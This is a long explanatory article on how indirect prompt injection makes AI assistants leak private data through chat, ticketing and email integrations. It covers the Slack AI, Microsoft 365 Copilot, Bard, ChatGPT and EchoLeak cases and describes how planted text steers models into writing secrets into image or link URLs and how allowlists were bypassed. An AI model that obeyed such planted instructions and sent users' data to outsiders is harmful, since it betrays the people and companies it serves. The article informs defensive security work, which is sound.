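# How prompt injection leaks data through the chat, ticketing and email integrations of AI assistants

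## How an assistant with access to messages can leak them

AI assistants are products built on language models that answer questions or carry out tasks using a person's or a company's data. Much of that data is in workplace chat, support tickets and email, and vendors sell connections to all of these. These connections have leaked private data. Since 2023, security researchers have shown many times that an outsider can cause an assistant to pass on messages and files that the outsider could never have opened. The outsider does this by supplying text that the assistant reads, sometimes just by sending an email. The technique is a form of prompt injection. Security engineers call the result exfiltration, which means the movement of private data to someone not entitled to it.

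### What an integration reads and does

An integration lets an assistant read from a service, act in it, or both. For example, the workplace chat service Slack offers a connector called an MCP server, named after the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting assistants to other software. According to Slack's documentation, an assistant can use this server to search messages and files, read the complete history of a channel and send messages to any type of conversation. Engineers usually call an assistant that takes actions through such tools an agent. Slack suggests building several agents, including one that drafts announcements about incidents and gathers the relevant context by itself.

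Ticketing connectors are similar. In *41 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, a running log of such leaks, the developer Simon Willison describes a connector from Atlassian, which makes the issue tracker Jira. The connector can summarise existing work and create new issues. Companies often link Jira to the help-desk service Zendesk, so a customer's email to support automatically becomes an internal ticket.

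A company's archive is too large to give to a model with every question, so the assistant first searches it for relevant material, a step called retrieval. Microsoft 365 Copilot is Microsoft's assistant for Office documents, Outlook email and Teams chat. According to Microsoft, when a user types a request, Copilot looks for relevant emails, chats and documents, adds what it finds to the request, and sends the combined text to the language model, which writes the answer. In Slack, ranking software similarly picks out the most relevant messages, and the model receives them with the question.

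Both vendors filter retrieval by the reader's permissions. Copilot can open only what the signed-in user can open. Slack's answers draw on public channels, the member's private channels and direct messages, and connected sources such as the sales database Salesforce. These rules stop one employee from using the assistant to read another's mail, but they check only who may read a message, not who wrote it. An inbox contains mostly other people's writing, much of it by strangers. A Slack channel can have members from several organisations, and Slack gives each outside partner its own searchable copy of the messages there. So when an employee asks about a late delivery, retrieval may return both a supplier's email and a confidential note on the supplier's contract, and the model receives them together as one text.

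### Why a model obeys a stranger's text

Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in September 2022, by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. In the early cases, the attacker was the user, who typed instructions meant to override the developer's. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift in 2023 to attacks in which a third party targets the user. In indirect prompt injection, someone plants instructions in content that the assistant will read later, such as a message, a ticket or an email, and the assistant follows them as if its user had given them.

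Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) first set out the idea in full in *Not what you've signed up for*. They argued that retrieval blurs the line between data and instructions, so processing a stranger's text comes close to running a stranger's code. They were able to steer Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, with text on a web page. For email, they built a mock assistant with an inbox, an address book and a tool for sending mail, and found that a malicious message could get the assistant to forward that message to the user's contacts. Because no real mailbox was involved, the experiment shows that the attack was possible but not how often it would work. Hardly any assistants that read email, hold personal data and send messages were on sale at the time, but the paper identified them as likely targets.

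The weakness arises because a language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and the retrieved messages as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and predicts what comes next. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025), written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with a database. A programmer can mark which part of a database query is the command and which is data, and the database engine will never execute the data. A language model has no such mechanism, and David C thinks it quite possible that prompt injection will never be cured as completely as SQL injection. Some researchers are trying to build such a mechanism into models. *ASIDE* (2025), for example, represents the same token differently depending on whether it belongs to an instruction or to data.

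Products label each part of the text they pass to a model as coming from the developer, the user or a tool, and AI companies train models to put the user's wishes above anything in a tool's output. This training only partly works. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) built probes, small classifiers that estimate from a model's internal state which source it attributes a passage to. This attribution depended more on how the passage sounded than on its label. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out private data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes found the least confusion about the source to 70% where they found the most.

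Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) complicate that account in *Readable Before Actionable*. They could read a passage's role from a model's internal state even after changing the passage's content and format, but this signal did not necessarily govern the model's next action. The model may lose track of who is speaking, or it may keep track and act on the text anyway, which leaves the mailbox owner no better off.

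Newer models resist prompt injection far better. The Decoder reports that in Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent, no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. OpenAI's August 2026 figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, reported in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, are more worrying for anyone connecting a mailbox. About 0.05% of direct attacks succeeded, compared with an average of 3.77% for instructions hidden in content that the agent processed.

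A model can also have a low failure rate without recognising where its text came from. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) tested models on harmful tasks in a simulated office. The requests came either from the user or from tool output disguised as a user message. Claude Opus 5 carried out 28.6% of the tasks when the user asked and 29.7% when the request came from tool output. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the figures were 49.8% and 47.8%. Opus 5 refused or failed most of the tasks, but the real source of the request made almost no difference. The tests placed text in the tool output unfiltered, which a commercial product might prevent, so these are not rates to expect in the field. They do suggest that some of the recent progress lies in recognising suspicious requests, which helps less when a request looks routine, such as "Summarise these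 notes and post them".

### Three conditions and a confused deputy

If the model cannot be relied on to ignore instructions from strangers, safety depends on the system around it. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named three conditions that together let an attacker steal data: the assistant has access to private data, it takes in untrusted content (any text or image that an attacker could control), and it can communicate externally. His list of affected products starts with ChatGPT in April 2023 and includes Slack's AI features in August 2024. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, found the same combination behind EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot.

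Removing any one of the three conditions stops the theft, even if the model still follows injected instructions. Vendors have mostly tried to block the way out, because an assistant with no private data is of little use and untrusted text can get in almost anywhere. But the conditions apply to everything a user has connected. One connector may supply the private data and another the way out, and neither vendor controls both. Slack warns its customers to think carefully before using its connector alongside others. Meeting all three conditions does not guarantee a leak, because models do not respond the same way every time, but an attacker who can send a second email can try again.

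The attacker never logs in to anything during such a theft. Security engineers have an older term, "confused deputy", for a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges on their behalf. An assistant that works with its owner's permissions fits this description. When a stranger prompts it to open a confidential file, the access check passes because the owner is entitled to the file. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and argues that designers should limit what a confused one can do. The post passes on a simple rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party.

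### A security team's assistant

Suppose a company's employees report suspicious emails to its security team. An assistant reads each reported email, searches the team's incident notes for similar cases, and posts a short summary in chat. Commercial products already do part of this. Microsoft's Phishing Triage Agent starts automatically when an employee reports an email, reads the message and decides whether the threat is real. Microsoft has since renamed it the Security Alert Triage Agent and extended it to other kinds of alert. An assistant in this role has to closely read emails that someone has already judged likely to be hostile.

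Suppose one reported email contains, next to a fake invoice, a request that the summary also cover the company's other open incidents. The assistant can open the notes on those incidents because the security team gave it permission. If the model treats the request as part of its task, it copies the notes into the summary. Whether anything leaks depends on where the summary goes. The security team's own channel would only show colleagues their own notes, but if the summary goes to a channel the company shares with a supplier, the supplier's staff can read about incidents they have no right to see. That is a leak even though the email's sender benefits only if they can see the channel too.

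| Place | Who can write to it | What the assistant reads there | Who receives what the assistant puts there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported emails | Anyone who can email an employee | The whole message | Nobody; it sends no replies |
| Incident notes | The security team | Every note the team can open | Nobody; it only reads them |
| Security team's channel | The security team | Nothing; it only posts | The security team |
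| Channel shared with a supplier | Staff of both companies | Nothing; it only posts | Staff of both companies |
| Web address inside a post | The assistant | Nothing | The chat service's preview software and the server at that address |

Under the rule that David C passes on, the assistant could not open the incident notes while handling the email, because the sender could not open them. This prevents the leak but also removes the lookup, which was half the reason for having the assistant. Restricting who can read the assistant's output takes away less of its usefulness. Microsoft has its agent write its verdict and reasons into the incident record, and tells customers to make sure that the people monitoring the agent have permissions equal to or higher than the agent's. Those people could already look up most of what the agent might reveal to them.

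### Outputs that people read and outputs that machines fetch

Restricting the audience works for replies, ticket comments and chat posts, which leak data only when the wrong person reads them. It doesn't work for the last row of the table, because any text added to a web address goes to the server with the request, and whoever runs the server can read it in the logs. The data has leaked by the time the server responds, whatever it sends back.

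Some of these requests happen only when a person clicks a link, and researchers call a leak that needs such a click "one-click". Software makes other requests automatically. If an assistant's answer contains the address of an image, the app may load the image to display it. Willison describes such rendered images as a common form of exfiltration. Chat services also fetch links. Slack's *Unfurling links in messages* says that, by default, Slack visits a page linked in a message and attaches a preview. Slack's robot reads the page's descriptive tags and, if they point to an image, fetches that too. Leaks through these automatic requests can be "zero-click", meaning that they require no click or other mistake by the victim.

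A channel with no outsiders in it can therefore still leak data, and so can a private conversation between one employee and an assistant. Checking the membership list won't reveal this risk, because it depends on which servers the app can contact. The app's developers decide that, for instance through a content security policy, which lists the servers from which a web page may load images and other content. Human approval also protects against leaks in text better than leaks through images. An employee who reviews a draft reply to a customer may notice somebody else's incident notes in it before sending it, but an image in the draft loads when the draft appears on the screen, before the employee has read anything.

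## 2023 to mid-2024: images in chat answers become a way out

The earliest publicly disclosed leaks from commercial assistants sent data out through rendered images. Roman Samoilenko found the problem in ChatGPT at the end of March 2023. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, found it independently a few days later. Over the next year and a half, Rehberger and others reported much the same flaw to one vendor after another. Their early demonstrations mostly extracted a user's own conversation or uploads, but vendors later relied on the resulting fixes to protect workplace email.

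### Why displaying a picture sends data

Chat products usually let the model format its answers in Markdown, which uses ordinary punctuation to mark headings, bold type, links and pictures. The model produces only text, so to show a picture it writes the picture's web address in Markdown. The app converts the Markdown into HTML, the language of web pages. The browser then requests the picture from the server named in the address, without asking the user, as it does for pictures on any web page.

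OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that websites commonly log the full address of each request, including any text added to its end. An attacker therefore needs only a server and some text that the assistant will read. If the model follows the instructions in that text, it writes an image address that points to the attacker's server and ends with something private, such as a summary of the conversation. The browser requests the image, and the attacker reads the summary in the log.

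A single image URL can hold a password or a short summary but not a whole mailbox. An attacker can partly get around this limit by having the model pick out the valuable part first.

Because the app makes the request, vendors could stop such a leak by changing which pictures the app loads.

### The reports of 2023

Rehberger reported the flaw in Bing Chat to Microsoft on 8 April 2023. The assistant could answer questions about the web page a user had open, so anyone who could put a comment or an advertisement on that page could pass text to it. Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat* describes a test page with Rehberger's instructions in one place and a secret in another. The assistant included an image address in an answer only after two turns of ordinary conversation, and his server then received a summary of the chat and the secret.

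Microsoft told Rehberger on 15 June that it had fixed the flaw. He dates the fix to May in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, written nearly three years later. His old tests no longer worked, at least partly because a new content security policy let the browser load images only from four of Bing's own servers and, at most, a few other places. The model could still write an image address on an attacker's server, but the browser would not request it.

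OpenAI received its report a day after Microsoft and responded very differently. According to Rehberger's *ChatGPT Plugins*, the company said that displaying images this way was a feature and that it planned no change. In Samoilenko's version of the attack, which Willison publicised on 14 April, the user had to copy text from a malicious website and paste it into ChatGPT. Rehberger pointed out that plugins, add-ons that let ChatGPT read web pages and use other services, would let an attacker reach users without that step.

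In May, Rehberger showed that a web page could make ChatGPT leak email from a user's connected mailbox. ChatGPT read the page through one plugin, fetched the user's latest email from Gmail through another, and sent out a summary of it by loading a web address. The leak worked without an image because ChatGPT had a tool that would open any address the model gave it.

Rehberger reported on 12 July that an uploaded file could make Anthropic's assistant, Claude, leak the earlier conversation through an image. Anthropic closed the report on 26 July, after changing Claude's app so that users had to click before it showed an image. A leak was still possible if the user clicked. In Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Claude Data Exfiltration Vulnerability Fixed*, Rehberger calls the fix imperfect but accepts that it stops the automatic leak.

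On 19 September 2023, Rehberger reported that a document containing an attacker's text could make Google's assistant Bard, since renamed Gemini, send out the chat history once the user brought the document into a conversation. Google had just connected Bard to users' Gmail, Docs and Drive, so an attacker could deliver the text by email or by sharing a document, without the recipient's consent. Rehberger writes in Embrace The Red's *Hacking Google Bard* that Google confirmed a fix on 19 October, after he asked for an update because he wanted to show the attack at a conference.

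Rehberger's slides for a talk that winter, Embrace The Red's *37C3 New Important Instructions*, list the fix status of seven products as of November 2023. Six had fixes, including the chat service Discord and the AI platforms that Microsoft and Google sell to developers, while ChatGPT was listed as "won't fix".

### Permitted servers that outsiders can use

Bard's content security policy blocked Rehberger's first attempt. But the policy allowed images from any server under two broad Google domains, where Google lets its customers run small programs. Rehberger set up a program there that copied each incoming request into his own document. The browser made the request because the address belonged to Google. Google fixed the flaw without changing the policy, and Bard still displayed images, so Rehberger supposed that a new filter was keeping data out of the image addresses.

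Writer, which sells a writing assistant that works with a company's own documents, had a similar gap because its policy permitted the whole domain of a cloud hosting service where outsiders can rent space. Kai Greshake, lead author of *Not what you've signed up for*, worked with the security firm PromptArmor to show that a web page could leak a customer's private files when a user asked for a summary of it. They reported this to Writer, with a video, on 29 November 2023. According to Willison, Writer replied on 5 December that it did not consider this a security issue. Willison wrote about the case on 15 December, and three days later the leak appeared to be fixed.

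A content security policy allows or blocks requests based on the server's address, regardless of who can read the logs there. A permitted server may also forward a request to another address. OpenAI warns that many legitimate sites redirect visitors, so checking only the first address can miss where the request ends up. Willison notes that the later EchoLeak attack got data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot through a permitted Teams address that forwarded requests.

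The policy can also vary with where the assistant runs. Microsoft builds Copilot into Word, Excel and SharePoint as well as its own chat page. Rehberger reports in *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* (Embrace The Red, 2026) that the allowlists differed between sites and were often too permissive. He does not consider them a reliable boundary for Copilot.

OpenAI took another approach in December 2023, when ChatGPT's web app began to send each image address to a checking service and display the image only if the service approved it. The day before, Rehberger had leaked a consenting victim's conversation in a live demonstration. Unlike a list of servers, this kind of check can examine the whole address, including any data in it. But OpenAI did not publish its criteria, and the iPhone app lacked the check. Rehberger found that small amounts of data still got through (*OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data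 Leak Vulnerability*, Embrace The Red). Willison (2023) called the fix "half-baked" and wondered why OpenAI had not simply blocked images from other sites.

The checking service had the same weakness as Writer's list. In October 2024 Rehberger told OpenAI that the service approved addresses at a cloud storage provider whose customers can read their own logs. When he published *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* on Embrace The Red, OpenAI had still not fixed some of the gaps he had reported. By then ChatGPT could draw on a user's past conversations, so attackers could steal more than in 2023. He dates the changes that stopped these attacks to around August 2025.

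### Microsoft 365 Copilot and email, August 2024

With the image route closed, an assistant could still leak data through a link if someone clicked it. Answers from Amazon Q for Business, a workplace assistant, could contain a link that carried the earlier conversation, so in January 2024 Amazon stopped the assistant from producing links at all. Willison understood at the time that Microsoft's workplace chat did the same. A month later, Rehberger sent Microsoft a working attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that depended on a link.

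The attack began with an email or shared document from an outsider. When the user asked Copilot about it, the injected instructions made Copilot search for other messages without asking for approval, then put the contents of one into a link to Rehberger's server. If the user clicked the link, the request sent those contents to the server. Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot* describes taking sales figures and the codes that Slack sends to confirm a login. The attack could also take other emails and documents that Copilot could open for that user.

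The automatic search made this more serious than the Bing Chat leak, in which the secret had to be on the page or in the conversation already. Here a stranger could send an email with instructions that controlled which of the user's other emails Copilot fetched. But the victim had to ask Copilot about the malicious message and then click a link. Rehberger demonstrated the attack on test data and did not report anyone using it against a real company.

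Rehberger first reported one component of the attack to Microsoft on 17 January 2024, and Microsoft closed the report the next day as low severity. On 10 February he sent a complete demonstration with the sales figures, and Microsoft opened an internal case three days later. In April the company asked for time until the end of May, so he left the attack out of a conference talk. By 2 July his demonstration had stopped working, and he disclosed the flaw in another talk on 24 August.

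Rehberger saw that Copilot no longer displayed links and asked Microsoft for details of the fix so that other vendors could learn from it, but received no answer. He had also recommended that Copilot stop searching on its own for as long as prompt injection has no fix, and he could not tell whether Microsoft had acted on that. A year later, Microsoft (2025) wrote in general terms that after his report on images it had blocked that route outright and then taken similar steps against other routes, including "certain untrusted links". The company prefers such blocks where possible because they work every time, whereas a filter for injected instructions will miss some.

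### The fixes that became standard

Refusing to load images from unknown servers became the usual remedy. GitHub adopted it for its programming assistant, Copilot Chat, in June 2024. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) says that Gemini does not display external images and removes suspicious links from its answers.

A newer rule checks the exact address instead of the server. OpenAI runs a crawler that records addresses it finds on the public web and has no access to users' conversations. ChatGPT loads an address automatically only if the crawler has already recorded it. The crawler will almost certainly not have recorded an address that the model has just composed to include private data, so ChatGPT looks for another site or warns the user before opening it. The web-fetching tool that Anthropic released to developers in September 2025 has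 a related rule and cannot open addresses that Claude has made up. Willison thought this would stop the common attacks, but he noticed that the tool accepts any address in a user's message, and many applications paste strangers' text into those messages.

Rehberger considers OpenAI's rule a significant improvement, though small amounts of data can still leak. He also doubts that every team at OpenAI will remember to apply it, because the earlier check was missing from the company's Mac and iPhone apps. As of spring 2026, he did not think Microsoft's Copilots used a similar rule.

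Vendors have adopted even the simple remedy unevenly. Google took from December 2023 until 18 April 2024 to fix its research tool NotebookLM, acting two days after Willison drew attention to the public report. Its corporate product Gemini Enterprise also leaked data through external images until Google fixed the flaw, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*. In December 2025 PromptArmor reported the same flaw in HuggingChat, a chat app from the AI company Hugging Face. It received no response and published its findings as *HuggingFace Chat Exfiltrates Data*.

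All of these fixes control what the assistant's own app loads. When an assistant posts a message in a chat service, the service may fetch a link preview under its own rules.

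## August 2024: Slack AI and the reach of public and shared channels

On 20 August 2024, a few days before Rehberger disclosed his attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, PromptArmor published a similar attack on Slack AI, which lets people ask questions about their Slack messages in ordinary language. Both attacks put private data into a link that the victim had to click. The Copilot attack also required the victim to ask about the attacker's email or document, but a Slack user could ask about their own note and Slack's search would fetch the attacker's message along with it.

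### How a message in a one-member channel reached a private answer

Any full member of a Slack workspace can open and search its public channels without joining them, while private channels are open only to the people in them. Slack AI followed the same rule, searching the user's private channels and every public channel, including those the user had never seen. Any colleague could therefore write text that might reach the model when the user asked a question.

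PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* describes a test with an API key, a kind of password that one program uses to log in to another. A user kept the key in a private channel with no other members. The attacker had an account in the same workspace but could not open that channel. The attacker created a public channel with no other members and posted instructions there. When the user asked Slack AI for the key, the search found both the user's note and the attacker's message, and the model received them together.

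The model followed the attacker's instructions and showed the user what looked like an error message, with a link for logging in again. The link's URL pointed to the attacker's server and contained the key. Nothing left Slack until the user clicked the link, which sent the key to the server's log.

The attacker did not need to write to the victim or use Slack AI. They also did not need to know the key, because the model filled it in. They did need some idea of what the victim would ask, because the search retrieves messages that look relevant to the question. PromptArmor suspected this was not much of a limit, since the user's question had also retrieved other messages about API keys, but it did not test how far the attack could go without a specific target.

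In a second test, the link contained no private data and led to a phishing page. The attacker's message mentioned a particular person, such as the victim's manager, and the link appeared when the victim asked for a summary of that person's messages. Although a malicious colleague can send a phishing link directly, this one came from Slack's own assistant.

The attack did not break Slack's access rules. Slack tells users that AI search answers will never contain "messages or files you don't have access to", and the victim had access to both the note and the public message. But the rules did not cover where a link in the answer might send the note's contents.

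### A citation that led to the victim's own note

Slack AI's answers can include numbered citations that link to the messages they draw on. In the API key test, the only citation led to the user's private channel. The answer did not cite the attacker's message, which had supplied the false error and the link. PromptArmor considered this a fault because an answer should cite every message that contributed to it. The attacker's message was also missing from the first page of ordinary search results.

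A suspicious user who followed the citation would have found a note they had written themselves, with nothing wrong in it. A security team investigating later might have had even less evidence. Slack says that search answers disappear when the user leaves the page and that no copy remains on its servers or the user's device. If this was already true in 2024, the team would have had neither the answer nor a pointer to the message that caused it. The message would still have been in a public channel, but the team would have needed to know what to search for to find it.

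In the phishing test, the citation did lead to the attacker's channel. PromptArmor called the behaviour "fairly stochastic", meaning it seemed partly random. Two tests are too few to show how often citations went wrong, but they show that an investigator could not rule out a channel just because the answer had not cited it.

Slack's staff told PromptArmor that the information in its first video was in a public channel, "as shown in the reference". PromptArmor's published account puts the key in a private channel, and the firm did not explain the difference. Perhaps the reference in the video led to the channel with the attacker's message, and Slack's staff wrongly assumed the key was there.

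### Six days from report to publication

PromptArmor reported the flaw to Slack on 14 August. Slack asked for more information the next day, and PromptArmor sent further videos and screenshots and said that it planned to publish. The two exchanged another question and answer on 16 August. On 19 August Slack replied that the evidence was insufficient. It said that all members could search messages in public channels and added, "This is intended behavior." PromptArmor published its findings the following day.

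Rehberger disclosed the Copilot attack more than six months after sending Microsoft a complete demonstration. PromptArmor waited six days before disclosing, saying that customers needed to know which settings to turn off. It was particularly worried that Slack AI had begun, on the day of the report, to use uploaded files and connected drives as well as messages.

PromptArmor had finished its tests before that change. It inferred that an employee might download a document containing an attacker's instructions and upload it to Slack, with the same result as the message in the public channel. The attacker would then not need a Slack account. PromptArmor thought this highly likely to work, and Rehberger's earlier attacks on Claude and Bard through files make it plausible, but the firm had not tried it on Slack AI. Techzine's *Slack AI tricked into helping hackers steal data* overstated this by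 attributing to PromptArmor the claim that injection through an uploaded PDF was already possible.

SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing* reports that Salesforce, which owns Slack, did not answer a question about files. PromptArmor advised administrators to stop Slack AI from reading files until Slack had fixed the problem. Slack still includes files in AI search by default, but administrators can restrict this.

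Slack released a patch on 20 August, the day PromptArmor published, although SC Media dates the patch to 21 August. In a statement on 21 August, Slack (2024) said that "under very limited and specific circumstances" someone with an existing account in the same workspace could "phish users for certain data", and that it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data. SC Media notes that Slack neither named PromptArmor nor directly confirmed that it had fixed the same issue. The statement refers to a researcher's blog post of 20 August, however, so there is little doubt that it concerns the issue PromptArmor reported. In ITPro's *Hackers could dupe Slack's AI features to expose private channel messages*, a spokesperson added that Slack would notify affected customers if it learned of any unauthorised access.

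Slack did not say in either statement what the patch changed. It evidently did not stop Slack AI from searching channels the user has not joined, because *Stanford Slack AI*, Stanford University's guide for its own users, still lists those channels among the tool's sources. Slack's current list of safeguards includes filtering web addresses to prevent phishing and controlling what the model receives to reduce prompt injection. The company does not say when it introduced these or whether either was part of the 2024 patch. If the address filter was the fix, Slack made much the same choice as Microsoft, blocking a route by which data could leak but still letting the assistant search other people's text.

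### An insider problem or a broken boundary

In its statement, Slack treated the flaw as a way for one account holder to trick another, and SC Media called it insider phishing. Much supports this reading, since the attacker needed an account and the victim had to ask a suitable question and then click. Slack's permissions further limited who could attack. According to Slack, as of April 2024 full members could create public channels by default, but guests (the limited accounts that companies give to contractors and other outsiders) could not. A contractor with a guest account therefore could not have repeated PromptArmor's test as published. Guests could post in channels they belonged to, but PromptArmor did not test an attack from a guest account.

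Private channels, however, exist largely to keep information from colleagues, so limiting the attack to colleagues does little to reduce the risk. If managers discuss redundancies in a private channel, most of the people who must not read the discussion have accounts in the same workspace. PromptArmor acknowledged that insiders had leaked data through Slack before, at companies including Disney and Uber. In its attack, though, the insider did not need access to the channel that held the data.

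Willison (2024), in *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection*, thought Slack's reply of 19 August showed that the company did not yet understand the problem. He stressed that the API key was only an example, and that attackers had many opportunities to plant text where Slack AI would read it. Slack correctly replied that every member may read public channels, but did not address members' ability to write in them, which made the attack possible.

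"Phish" also understates what happened in the first test. In ordinary phishing, the victim types a password into a fake page, so someone who clicks the link and then closes the page has usually lost nothing. Here the link's address already contained the key, so clicking it would leak the key even if the victim closed the page immediately.

Treating the August 2024 attack as an insider threat describes fairly well who could have carried it out, although Slack's condition was only that the attacker have an account, which an intruder with a stolen login would also have met. It explains much less about what went wrong, which was that the assistant let text from someone with no access to the private channel determine what happened to that channel's contents. The rule that David C passes on, under which a model's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing, would have prevented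 this. It would also have made Slack AI far less useful, because an answer could never combine a public message with a private one that the public message's author could not open. Later disclosures include similar disputes over how serious a leak is.

### How outsiders come to be in a company's chat

Workplace chat also includes many people from outside the organization. Slack and Microsoft Teams offer several ways to add them, which differ in who has to agree and in how much the outsider can then read.

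| Route | How an outsider gets in | What the outsider can read |
|---|---|---|
| Slack guest account | A workspace owner or administrator invites them | The channels they belong to, including past messages |
| Slack Connect channel | The organisation that owns the channel invites the other organisation | The channels to which they have an invitation |
| Teams guest account | The company invites them to join a team | The team's conversations and shared files |
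| Teams shared channel | Both organisations set up the connection, and the channel's owner adds the person | That channel, including past messages |
| Teams external chat | They start a chat and the employee accepts it | That chat |

Guest accounts suit people who work closely with the company. Slack gives contractors, interns and clients as examples. It allows up to five free single-channel guests for every paid member, so a workspace can have more guests than employees. Microsoft says a company can give a guest in Teams nearly all the abilities of an ordinary team member.

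Slack Connect links workspaces instead, so people from each organisation keep their own accounts. According to Slack, a single channel can include up to 250 organisations, and users see a banner when outsiders are present. Slack does not allow outsiders in a workspace's general channel, and administrators can restrict who may invite them to other channels. These controls limit what a partner can read, but the company's own assistant can still search the partner's messages because each organisation has a searchable copy of the channel.

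Shared channels in Teams work in a similar way, but administrators in both organisations must first configure a connection between their directories before anyone can join from outside. Microsoft says new members can see all earlier conversations in the channel, so people who join later can read what an assistant has already posted. A summary of a contract negotiation might be harmless while only colleagues are in the channel, but become a leak when someone adds the supplier six months later.

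Of these, external chat is most like email. By default, Microsoft lets employees chat with people from any outside organisation that also permits it, but companies can limit this to particular domains. Employees can accept or block a chat that an outsider starts, and accepting it gives the outsider no access to teams or files. However, Microsoft 365 Copilot searches a user's Teams chats, so text from an accepted chat may reach the model much as an email would.

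### When the whole channel sees the answer

The attack on Slack AI needed a link because only the person asking could see the answer. Slack lets that person share an answer with a channel, but asks them to review it first. If an assistant replies in the channel, its reply can expose private data to everyone there without a link. This can happen without an attacker, for example if an employee asks about a supplier's contract in a channel that includes the supplier's staff.

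Checking permissions is harder when the assistant answers in a channel than when it answers one person privately, because it can safely use only material that every member can already open. In a channel shared with a supplier, that excludes everything the company keeps from the supplier, which is most of what an employee might want the assistant to look up.

Microsoft's channel agent, an assistant for a single Teams channel that was still in preview in April 2026, applies a less strict rule. It draws on the channel's messages, files and meetings, and anyone in the channel can see its replies. According to Microsoft, the agent will not use a file that the person asking cannot open. If that person can open the file but other members may not be able to, the agent shows the asker the response and asks whether to share it. The employee can see exactly what would be shared but has to remember who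 else is in the channel.

Other material gets less protection than files. If the agent attends a meeting, it summarises the transcript and gives users 24 hours to reject the summary. If they don't, it keeps the summary and can use it to answer any channel member, including people who were not at the meeting and cannot open the transcript. Microsoft also warns that the agent may gather context across information barriers, which some companies use to stop certain groups of employees from communicating. When the agent uses a document with a sensitivity label, the label appears above the answer, but its restrictions do not apply to the answer's text.

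Microsoft chose a much simpler rule for outsiders: the agent does not work in channels that include them. Office 365 for IT Pros' *The Channel Agent Brings AI Interactions to Teams Channels* (2026) describes a test in which the agent declined to answer in a shared channel with external members, and reports the same result in teams with guests. The reviewer called the restriction "just silly", since companies that pay for Copilot are often the ones with guests and shared channels, and guessed that a permissions issue was the cause. Microsoft gives no reason. The restriction strongly protects against this kind of leak, because no outsider in the channel can read the agent's answers or write messages for it to read. Instructions could still arrive in a file or on a web page.

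This restriction applies to one product, not to Teams as a whole. Microsoft's *Collaborate with external participants in a shared channel (IT Admins)* notes that outside participants in a shared channel can use the host company's custom apps. In a Slack Connect channel, only the company's own people can use its custom apps, but everyone can see what those apps post. Slack also lets a company build a workflow that summarises public channels with AI and posts the summary in a conversation. Unlike a search answer, the summary stays there for as long as the company keeps its messages.

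Some assistants do not use the permissions of the person asking. The security company Tenable describes one example, Claude Tag, an Anthropic agent that people can call on in Slack. An administrator gives the agent its own identity and permissions, and everyone who uses it in a channel shares them. Slack's integrations for GitHub, Jira and Asana instead use each user's own account and can access only what that user can. With a shared identity, an employee may learn something from the agent that they could not have looked up, so the administrator has to choose permissions that suit everyone who can direct it or read its replies. Tenable lists separate controls over who may direct the agent, including a required login.

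Web searches found no public report of an assistant leaking data through a Slack Connect channel or a Teams shared channel. This is weak evidence that it has not happened, because the leak would probably look like an ordinary post. The people best placed to recognise it as somebody else's private information would be the company's own staff, if they happened to read the channel. Willison (2024) pointed out in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, the day after PromptArmor's disclosure, that link previews can leak data even from a channel with no outsiders in it.

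## Early 2025: EchoLeak and the unread email

PromptArmor's attack on Slack AI worked only if the attacker had an account in the victim's workspace and the victim clicked a link. In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research team of the security start-up Aim Security, reported to Microsoft an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that needed neither. An outsider sent an employee an email. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question, private data left the company as the answer appeared on the screen. Aim Labs named the flaw EchoLeak, and it is listed as CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft fixed it in May, and the two companies made it public on 11 June.

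### From the inbox to the attacker's server

Aim Security co-founder Adir Gruss said the team spent about three months working out how Copilot operated (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*). The team was looking for an equivalent of the zero-click attacks already known on mobile phones.

Only a company's employees can put questions to its Copilot, but anyone can add to the material it searches by sending an email. Aim Labs' *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’* (Ravia, 2025) describes an attack that used such an email, which the employee did not have to open. When the employee asked Copilot a question to which the email seemed relevant, retrieval added it to the text the model read, alongside the company's own material. The injected instructions in the email made the model choose the most sensitive item in that text and write it into the address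 of an image. The browser requested the image immediately, and the request carried the data out.

The attack was zero-click, but the victim still had to use Copilot. In Aim Labs' account, nothing happened until the victim asked a question that led Copilot to retrieve the email. Some press reports missed this. Goldman wrote that Copilot scans a user's email in the background, and heise online's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents* also described the assistant as reading the message on its own. Because the attack depended on a question, the attacker could not choose the moment and had to guess what the employee would ask about. Aim Labs did not know how Copilot's search engine ranked messages, but its demonstration email came up for questions on various everyday topics. It published no success rate. The attacker could also wait, because the email stayed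 in the mailbox and Copilot might retrieve it for a later question. Brodt and colleagues therefore classify EchoLeak's persistence as dependent on retrieval.

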